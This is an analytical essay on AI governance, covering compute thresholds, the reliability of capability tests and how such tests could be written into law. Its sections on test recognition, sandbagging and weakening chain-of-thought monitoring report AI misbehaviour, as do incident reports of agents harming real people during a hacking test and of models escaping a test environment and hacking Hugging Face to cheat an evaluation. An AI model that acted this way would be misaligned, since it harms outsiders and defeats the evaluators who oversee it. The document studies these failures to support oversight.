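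The audit would cover only chips the auditor knew about. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could get around almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. There is plenty of it outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

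### Training across many sites

In 2024, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional that a developer could divide a training run among several data centres, making its full scale harder for a government to see. This objection is strongest against rules that require a data centre to identify any customer using enough compute to train a regulated model, because the developer might not use that much at any one site.

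Dividing a run this way makes the total harder to confirm but does not change the developer's legal duty, because the thresholds count a model's operations wherever they take place. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, by Seferis and Fist, examines attempts to split or modify workloads to avoid regulation. It concludes that cloud companies could probably detect such attempts, given realistic assumptions about what they can observe. If a developer used several cloud companies, those companies would probably need to share information with each other or with a regulator.

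Leading developers can already train a model across several of their own sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra in 2023. According to Transformer, this is less efficient, but most companies would have needed to do it for a run of 10²⁷ operations because they lacked enough chips in one place. A regulator can deal with these cases fairly easily, since it already knows the company and can demand a single total for all its sites. Ball was also not very worried about the leading companies hiding their training.

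Training over the internet on chips with many owners would be harder to monitor, but the best-known early example was small. In 2024, Prime Intellect and contributors on three continents trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. That comes to about 6 × 10²² operations, less than a hundredth of the European threshold and less than a thousandth of the American ones.

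Ball also listed technical obstacles to distributed training. Distant chips have to exchange updates to billions of numbers and stay synchronised, and in 2024 nobody knew whether this would work at frontier scale across different owners and types of hardware. For now, distributed training is a weak objection to using compute to find the first models with a new capability. The objection will become stronger if the technique improves or if dangerous models need much less compute, though a fixed threshold would miss many of those models even if they were trained in a single building.

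### What regulators can check today

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers to check a compute figure. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from providers, evaluate their models and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can ask how a provider arrived at its compute figure and request the supporting records. But the guidelines do not set up routine audits of these figures, and the Commission must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may have to trust its judgement.

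In the United States, outsiders still depend heavily on AI companies' cooperation to see their records. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. These evaluators could confirm much more than anyone working from rental records or power data.

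A recent review suggests that the public would still see only part of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the information it removed was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that its findings depended on redacted material. Compute records raise the same problem, because a full set would show rivals how a company trains its models.

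Regulators can identify the companies with enough chips to cross a compute threshold and rule out many smaller ones. A company can also give a usable estimate of the compute used to train a particular model. An auditor can check that estimate with existing methods, but needs the right to compare the developer's logs with records from whoever supplied the chips. Nobody has yet shown that an auditor can account for all the computing at a frontier company closely enough to rule out an undeclared training run of 10²⁶ operations.

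## How reliable capability tests are

A capability test can understate a model's abilities if the testers fail to bring some of them out. An auditor checking a compute figure can look for operations that the developer left out, but no log records the abilities that testers missed. A test can also overstate what a model can do, for instance if the test questions were in the model's training data. Better statistics correct only some of these errors.

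### Why a test gives a lower bound

A capability test sets a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that solves a hard problem without leaked answers has the ability to solve it, but one that fails may have it too, because the testers may have worded the prompt badly, withheld a useful tool, allowed too little time or given up too soon. Good elicitation raises the bound towards the model's real ability, but testers can't tell from the score alone how large the remaining gap is.

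The evaluator METR got different results for the same models when it changed the software that runs its tests. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. On the same tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. GPT-4o dropped from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. The margins of error are wide, but a task-by-task comparison confirmed that o3 and GPT-4o did worse with the new software, even though METR had no reason to make either model look weak.

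Customers may also have better tools than the testers. The forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes METR for not testing models inside Claude Code or Codex, the programs that many software engineers use to run them. It attributes much of the improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 to those programs. If that is right, METR's tests missed part of a gain that was available to any subscriber.

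Using more computing power per answer can also raise a score. In a 2025 call for research proposals, the funder Open Philanthropy noted that leading models scored under 2% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at its release, and that OpenAI's o3 later scored 25%. But o3 used far more computing power per problem, and OpenAI ran the test itself with access to the benchmark, so the two scores do not show how much of the gain came from a better model.

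Realistic tools can make a test dangerous to run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, gave agents internet access in a hacking test because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and then resumed most of its testing. The restrictions are sensible, but they may make an agent look less capable than it is if they leave it with fewer tools than an attacker would have.

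### What a run of failures can exclude

Suppose testers want to show that a model succeeds at a dangerous task less than 5% of the time. A model that succeeded on exactly 5% of attempts would fail n times in a row with probability 0.95ⁿ. This probability first falls below 5% at n = 59, so the testers need 59 straight failures to rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence. If one attempt succeeds, they need 93 attempts in all.

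| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

METR typically gives a model eight attempts at each task. This works well for METR because it combines results from more than 200 tasks, but eight failures would provide much less information about a single critical task. Ruling out a success rate of 5% or more on that task with 95% confidence would take 59 straight failures, which would be expensive if each attempt took an agent a day. Even a 5% success rate can be worrying, because an attacker who could make 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

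Scores on question sets have a similar problem. If a model answers 70% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 points either way. If the cut-off for some duty were 75%, this model would be below it on paper, though its true rate could be 76%. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 2,000 questions.

Near a cut-off, luck can decide the outcome. A model with a true success rate of 72% would score below a 70% cut-off on about a quarter of 200-question tests. A developer who tried four different sets of questions and reported only the lowest score would have about a two-thirds chance of reporting a score below the cut-off.

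The formula also assumes that the questions are independent of each other. If the 200 questions came in 40 groups of five, and a model tended to get a whole group right or wrong, the test would be closer to a 40-question test, with a margin of about 14 points. METR handles this by giving less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

### Leaked questions

A model that has seen a test's answers in training can score well without the ability the test is meant to measure. Its score is then no longer a lower bound on that ability. Developers train models on enormous amounts of text from the internet, so this can happen by accident.

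Testers can look for leaks by comparing a model's results on public and private questions. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates each model's time horizon without them. The time horizons usually rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell 40%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes.

A leak would produce such a difference, but Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. Nearly all of the difference came from four research-engineering tasks from RE-Bench, and Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere. METR thinks the scores are probably legitimate and that a few tasks can swing the result. It had no private RE-Bench tasks to compare them with, because all five are public. Open Philanthropy recommends keeping a representative set of each test's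 tasks private, which would make such comparisons easier to interpret.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops distinguishing between strong models once they can all pass it, a problem known as saturation. MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, is a typical example. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 later scored 86.4%. Since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, and they can't legitimately score much higher because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test from early 2025, is also becoming saturated. Lee gives the best score at its release as 13.4%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools.

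Time horizons saturate differently. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. The model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task of length h. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if the horizon is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% length is about 1.2 hours.

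To estimate h, METR needs both tasks the model passes and tasks it fails. Opus 4.6 passed so many of the hardest tasks that the 95% interval around its 12-hour horizon ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take the 12-hour figure literally and found it very hard to tell capability levels apart in that range.

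Choices in the analysis also matter more when a model is near the limit of what a test can measure. METR checked how several reasonable changes to the analysis, and one artificial one, would affect the 12-hour estimate. The percentages are METR's figures for recent or leading models in general.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out public tasks | Falls to 7 hours 11 minutes |
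| Pretend the model passed every task under 15 minutes | Falls to 9 hours |
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | 10% to 15% lower |
| Correct for errors in the human times | About 30% lower, but possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% |

Oddly, giving Opus 4.6 credit for the easy tasks it failed would lower its horizon. Those failures make the curve slope more gently, which raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks. Without them, the curve would drop more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

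The human times are also a weak point. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether a model has passed a given level, which is what a cut-off depends on.

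Equal percentage increases in METR's time horizon do not represent equal gains in ability either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

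By June 2026, METR could not put an upper bound on Claude Mythos 5's capabilities, even after running the model on 38 of METR's hardest tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had ever solved. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, focus on the wrong measures of success. People found these problems by reading the model's work, and a pass rate would not have captured them.

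### METR's November 2026 update

METR tried to extend the range of its tests in November. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to speeding up AI research. They timed people on tasks, estimated how hard the tasks were, and published diagnostics for their time horizons. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, describes a large suite with tasks far longer than METR's earlier ones and more open-ended work. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. In METR's earlier data, time horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2023.

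The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, and models did much worse on these. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but thought much more work was needed.

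Long tasks with checkable answers are expensive to use. Lee reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to leave their jobs to do it. Timing one person is not enough, because METR finds that 20% of individual attempts are off by more than a factor of about three.

Judgement tasks have no answer key. A program can check whether code runs faster, but a person has to decide whether a proposed evaluation is useful, and experts may disagree. This matters for AI research because researchers have to choose what to work on. It also means that scores rise fastest on the work that is easiest to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically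 and so train on them most easily.

In the discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one argument is that longer tasks will become exponentially harder to build and less informative to evaluators, because few jobs that take a person more than 16 hours are self-contained. A proposed alternative is to calibrate AI systems against tasks of known difficulty, then have them estimate the difficulty of others. That would remove most of the cost of timing people, but the test would depend on the judgement of systems similar to those it measures.

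### From a benchmark to real harm

A precise score is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. Open Philanthropy asks for tests with construct validity, meaning that high scores go with high performance in the real activity and low scores with low performance. Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, measures skills that a serious attacker would need, but does not directly test whether a model can find the most valuable unknown software flaws. On the biology benchmark LAB-Bench, one Claude model had matched or beaten human experts in two of five categories by 2025, but this does not show that the model could help make a weapon.

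Tests of basic knowledge are better at ruling out a danger than at confirming it. If a model can't answer basic questions about handling a virus, even when testers try hard to draw out its abilities, it is unlikely to be able to guide someone through a much harder project. A model that answers them all may still not be dangerous, and testers need a harder test to find out. Many early safety tests were of this kind, so they stopped being informative just as models became capable enough to worry about.

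Programming benchmarks tend to overstate how useful a model is at work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers of software projects rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench, a popular coding test, because the code was poor or broke a project's conventions.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds a much larger gap. Naam converted benchmark scores into time horizons at an 80% success rate and compared them with data OpenAI and Google had published on their internal AI use. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, Naam estimates a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes.

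These ratios probably exaggerate the difference. Naam derived the long horizons from Epoch's index instead of running METR's tasks, and some of the work staff give a model may be impossible. If more than a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would never reach 80% success. But a gap that large is unlikely to come entirely from these problems.

A model's poor reliability at work is only partly reassuring about misuse. An employer wants almost every code change to be correct and easy to maintain, while someone breaking into a computer can choose a weak target, try many times and succeed once with badly written code. A biological attack requires materials and laboratory work, which programming tests do not measure.

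Trials with human users avoid some of this guesswork, but they are also getting harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many software developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once, which makes it difficult to measure how much time AI saves on each one. METR was therefore redesigning its trials and exploring other evidence, including automated analysis of records of agents at work.

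### Models that recognise a test

All of these statistics depend on the model trying. A model that recognises a test could hold back, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Testers can therefore no longer assume that a model will mistake a test for real work. The figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 hid any ability, though, because an alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave.

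Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would be worse than poor elicitation because more testing would not reveal it. A model that intentionally failed a task 59 times would seem to have a success rate below 5%, and another thousand failures would make testers more confident in that wrong estimate. Open Philanthropy's 2025 list of open questions included how easily someone could train a model to fail without detection and whether extra training could reliably undo it.

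One of the more promising checks is to train the model briefly on correct answers to similar problems, then test it again. If its score jumps after a few examples, it probably already had the ability, since so few examples are unlikely to have taught it. This check requires correct answers, which are scarce for the most dangerous tasks, and access to train the model, which outside testers may not have.

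Evaluators can also monitor a model's chain of thought, which might reveal a plan to fail a test deliberately. METR had access to the model's reasoning when it tested Mythos 5.1. But AISI warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, so a lack of suspicious reasoning is becoming less reassuring.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had to act on uncertain test results when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had been able to show that every earlier model was safely below its weapons threshold, which then also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. It could not show this for Opus 4, so it applied the stricter safeguards, as its policy required, although it had not concluded that the model needed them.

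In an uplift trial described in the Opus 4 system card, participants drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had the model scored 63%, each plus or minus 13 points. Scores were about two and a half times as high with the model, but the margins were wide enough that the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Anthropic considered the result too close to its level of concern to rule out the danger. The trial also scored only the plans, so even an exact result would not have shown whether participants could carry them out in a laboratory.

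Anthropic's decision to apply the safeguards without waiting for proof that Opus 4 was dangerous made sense. Unnecessary safeguards would block some biology questions and add security work, whereas waiting might have meant learning of the danger from an attack. Anthropic could also relax the safeguards if later tests were reassuring.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it applied its stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent without definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic kept its safeguards for later leading models, and after its firmer judgement on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it no longer had to justify them by uncertainty. That judgement came 16 months after the release of Opus 4 and concerned a much stronger model, so it does not settle whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

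A precautionary rule could become useless if testers could never rule out danger for any new model. Anthropic has avoided this so far. Its June 2026 judgement on Claude Sonnet 5 suggests that its tests could still distinguish a weaker model from the leading ones, though they had not been able to establish whether Opus 4 was above or below the danger threshold.

### What better testing can fix

Defenders of capability tests can accept most of these criticisms and still argue that the results are useful, because testers can state how uncertain a score is and reduce that uncertainty by adding questions. When METR expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and doubled the number of long ones, the upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. Adding tasks reduces the effect of luck, and adding long ones also postpones saturation. An interval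 does not account for a leaked question or a missing tool, because it covers only the variation that the testers know about.

Combining several kinds of evidence helps when their errors have different causes. Suppose three tests each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in only 0.8% of cases. But if all three miss it for the same reason, such as poor elicitation or a model that deliberately underperforms, the figure stays at 20%. Three similar sets of multiple-choice questions are therefore much less informative than a combination of one such set, an expert red-team exercise and a trial with human users.

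METR combined evidence in this way for Mythos 5.1, adding its own tests, including one of reasoning about concepts, to information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.2, METR relied mainly on the model's strong result in a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic. People who use a model every day may notice an ability or weakness that a benchmark misses. But much of this evidence comes from the developer, so an outsider who doubts one part of it may have reason to doubt the rest.

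With standard elicitation, every tester would use and publish the same tools, number of attempts and spending limit, so a difference between two scores would be more likely to reflect a difference between the models. AISI's free testing software, Inspect, already gives evaluators a common base. But a standard set-up can suit one model better than another. When METR moved to Inspect, o3's time horizon fell and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose. A fixed standard would also fall behind the tools that customers use, so testers looking for a model's maximum ability would still need to try whatever works best for that model.

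The most direct answer to the lower-bound problem is to apply safeguards whenever tests cannot rule out a danger, so that nobody has to prove a model is dangerous first. This also gives developers a reason to test well, since weak tests would not rule out the danger. That incentive exists only if the people judging the results treat a model's failure as inconclusive when testers made little effort to draw out the ability. Even a careful version of the rule can fail if a model sandbags, because testers who don't detect that it is hiding its ability could wrongly conclude that the danger has been ruled out.

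## What it takes to write a capability test into law

Suppose testers had a reasonably good way to find out whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. A statute requiring developers to pass that test would still have to define the ability, say who chooses the test, set a pass mark and make sure testers try hard enough. It would also need a date for the test, a competent tester with access to the model, and a way to dispute the result. Some of these requirements conflict.

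### Defining the capability and choosing the test

A court has to be able to tell whether a model has the ability the statute describes. Under Anthropic's wording, "significantly help", the company's staff make that judgement. A legislature could instead specify the people, the task and the improvement. For example, it could cover any model that doubles the share of biology graduates who complete a certain laboratory procedure. But a model that did not help with that procedure might still help with another step of a biological attack.

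A test named in a statute soon becomes outdated. If a 2021 law had covered every model scoring above 80% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, it would have covered GPT-4 and every leading model since 2024, and by now it would also cover many weaker models. An agency can replace an outdated test much faster than a legislature can. But whoever chooses the test decides, in practice, which companies have to pay for safeguards. Legislators can limit that power by listing the dangers the agency may test for and requiring it to consult and publish its reasons.

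The agency then has to decide whether to publish the test. If it does, developers can see what the law requires and researchers can find the test's mistakes, but developers can also train for it. Keeping the test secret makes that harder, but a developer that fails then cannot check whether a question was wrong or the marking unfair.

School exam boards publish the syllabus and old papers but keep the next paper secret. A regulator could do much the same, and let an independent reviewer examine the secret questions if a developer disputes its model's result. Even old questions from biology tests might help an attacker, so those would have to stay secret too, and the developer would have to rely on the reviewer.

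### The pass mark and the burden of proof

A pass mark needs a rule about who has to prove what. In the earlier example of an uplift trial, 5 of 50 people succeeded without the model and 15 of 50 with it, a gain of 20 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that gain is

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.15

so the true gain could be anywhere from about 5 to 35 points. Suppose the law requires safeguards for any model that raises success by more than 15 points. If the regulator has to prove that the model is over the limit, it cannot, because the gain might be only 5 points. If the developer has to prove that the model is under the limit, it cannot do so either, because the gain might be 35. The same trial therefore leads to opposite legal results under the two rules. With 500 people in each group, the margin would shrink to about 5 points and the regulator could just about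 prove its case, but few testers could afford a trial with 1,000 novices.

A law can also use two thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite British nuclear regulation, which treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An AI law could similarly require cheap, reversible safeguards for models that score between its two thresholds while testing continues.

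### Elicitation, timing and access

The right prompts and tools change every few months, so a statute cannot list them. It can instead require testers to work at least as hard as a likely attacker would, and treat any weaker test as invalid.

The law must also say when the test takes place. A test after training is too late to govern the training itself or to protect a half-finished model from theft. The law could require lighter tests during training, for instance each time the number of operations used doubled, which would mean seven tests between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations. Compute would then determine when developers test, even though the law is based on capability. But a half-trained model has had no post-training, so it would seem less capable than it would after release, unless testers first gave a copy some quick post-training.

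Developers know their own models best and already have the equipment to test them, but they lose money if they find a danger, because it leads to safeguards and delay. A private tester that the developer chooses and pays wants to be hired again, so it has a milder form of the same conflict of interest. The regulator could instead assign testers and pay them from a fund to which all large developers contribute.

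Testers also need to be able to contain the models they test. In July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A law that requires more tests of hacking ability should specify how securely developers must run them.

Testers need access to a version of the model without its usual refusals, since someone who stole the model could remove them. They also need information about its training. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) cites OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" as a reason for more confidence that the test results for GPT-5 were not misleading. A statute could require such answers and punish false ones.

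A developer that disputes a result needs the transcripts, the scoring and a chance to have someone else repeat the test. It also needs to know whether safeguards apply during the appeal. If an appeal takes a year, that may matter more than the outcome, because the model could easily have fallen behind the frontier by then. Anthropic, for example, released Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 two months apart.

### What the European code requires

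The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, and a code of practice supplies most of the detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a company following it complies with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign. The table summarises the code's provisions, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

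| Question for a statute | The code's answer |
|---|---|
| Which capabilities? | At least those behind four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Which test? | The provider chooses, using methods that are at least state of the art |
| What pass mark? | The provider defines measurable risk tiers and adds a safety margin |
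| How much elicitation? | Enough to match the relevant attackers and the expected use of the model |
| When? | A full assessment before release, with lighter tests at trigger points throughout the model's life |
| Who runs it? | A qualified team at the provider, and usually independent outside evaluators |
| What access? | Where appropriate, the model's reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards; for most tests, at least 20 business days |
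| How can the provider contest the result? | No procedure, since the provider judges its own results |

The code requires tests to be reproducible and to reflect how the model would behave outside the test. Testers must also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The code suggests allowing 20 business days for testing, twice what METR had for Claude Mythos 5.1.

The code is much weaker on the pass mark. Each provider decides what level of risk is acceptable and must justify that decision to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. It may not release a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that providers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that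 would make such choices visible without dictating them.

A provider can skip outside evaluation in two cases: if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early and found nobody qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. A provider that finds nobody has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. According to The Decoder, the first draft named the AI Office as a possible pre-release tester. The final version doesn't, but it keeps outside evaluation despite talk of removing it, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025).

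By the time it releases the model, the provider sends the AI Office a report redacted only where national security law requires. The public gets at most a summary. The report has to include all the relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a software fault had spoiled 10% of the attempts, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including a spoiled one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and would need 29 to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

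### The Commission's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents under Article 91 of the Act, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93. For an evaluation, it can request access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to run it. It can fine a company just for refusing a request for information, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026). Companies can challenge a fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

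The evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect. The experts who led drafting of the code's safety chapter had wanted 100, and had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be subject to the chapter.

METR's autumn 2026 assessment at Anthropic gives a rough idea of how much the unit's 36 people could evaluate. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks, to study one question at one company. At that rate, evaluating four risks a year at each of 15 providers would take about 1,650 person-weeks. Thirty-six people working 44 weeks a year supply only 1,584, which would leave nobody to read the providers' reports. Evaluating five providers would take about a third of the unit's time. The unit could therefore probably check the leading companies, but it would need outside experts to evaluate every provider every year.

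The Commission has not publicly reported running an evaluation under Article 92. Its first big case began with an incident rather than a test. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. If it doesn't, the Act could fail to cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development.

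The European Commission is also considering closer access. Its *Call for participants* asks for expert advice on embedded evaluations, and Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows what outsiders can do with that kind of access. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic for the work.

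METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, which is close to the doubling in the company's threshold for automated AI research. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its estimate from Anthropic's capability index was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the company had crossed the threshold, so under a law with the same threshold, the case would depend on who had the burden of proof.

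Outside access revealed that Anthropic was less sure than readers of its own reports could have known. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private report called a speed-up of more than 2 plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about overall risk.

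Outsiders still could not check METR's review, because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but says that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what was removed. The redactions matter more because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and another expert might have read it differently.

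A committee of the British House of Commons asked about the redactions in November. White (2026) replied for the company, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that it could not share the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. The company's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason to keep them from competitors, but a law could still require the company to show them to a regulator or a judge in private.

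Since October, Anthropic has given METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can still require redactions.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. SE Gyges rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), arguing that METR has too few staff, that its people have close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR discloses those ties, and its willingness to publish unwelcome findings counts in its favour. The point about authority is harder to answer, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors and only a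 statute could put an AI evaluator in the same position.

METR also worked from records and interviews. It neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it was checking Anthropic's measurements more than making its own.

### Cars that recognised the test

Vehicle emissions law has used binding performance tests for decades. A manufacturer cannot sell a new type of car in the EU or the United States until the car meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. For many years, approval depended on a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds.

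Volkswagen wrote software that recognised this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The software turned the emissions controls fully on only when the car seemed to be in a laboratory. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that some of the company's diesel cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides in normal driving. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The law already banned such "defeat devices", but the ban had little effect until researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure the cars' emissions on ordinary roads.

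Regulators then made the tests harder to recognise. The American agency told manufacturers it would add unannounced driving conditions. The EU adopted a more realistic laboratory test in 2017 and added a road test. It also gave the Commission power, from 2020, to check cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

Road tests were more realistic than laboratory tests but less exact. The EU set a looser limit for them to allow for this and to give manufacturers time to adapt. In the laboratory, diesel cars could emit 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. On the road, new types of diesel car could at first emit 2.1 times as much (168 milligrams), and later 1.5 times as much (120 milligrams). An AI law that moved from benchmarks to more realistic trials would probably need a similar allowance.

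An AI law could copy the unannounced tests and the checks after release, and ban developers from training a model to hide its abilities. But that ban would not be enough, because a model may recognise a test without anyone intending it to. Mythos 5.2 often appears to recognise tests. Checks in ordinary use would also reveal less about a model than about a diesel car, which emits nitrogen oxides on every trip. A model's ability to help make a weapon may not show until someone asks for that help.

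### Four legal designs

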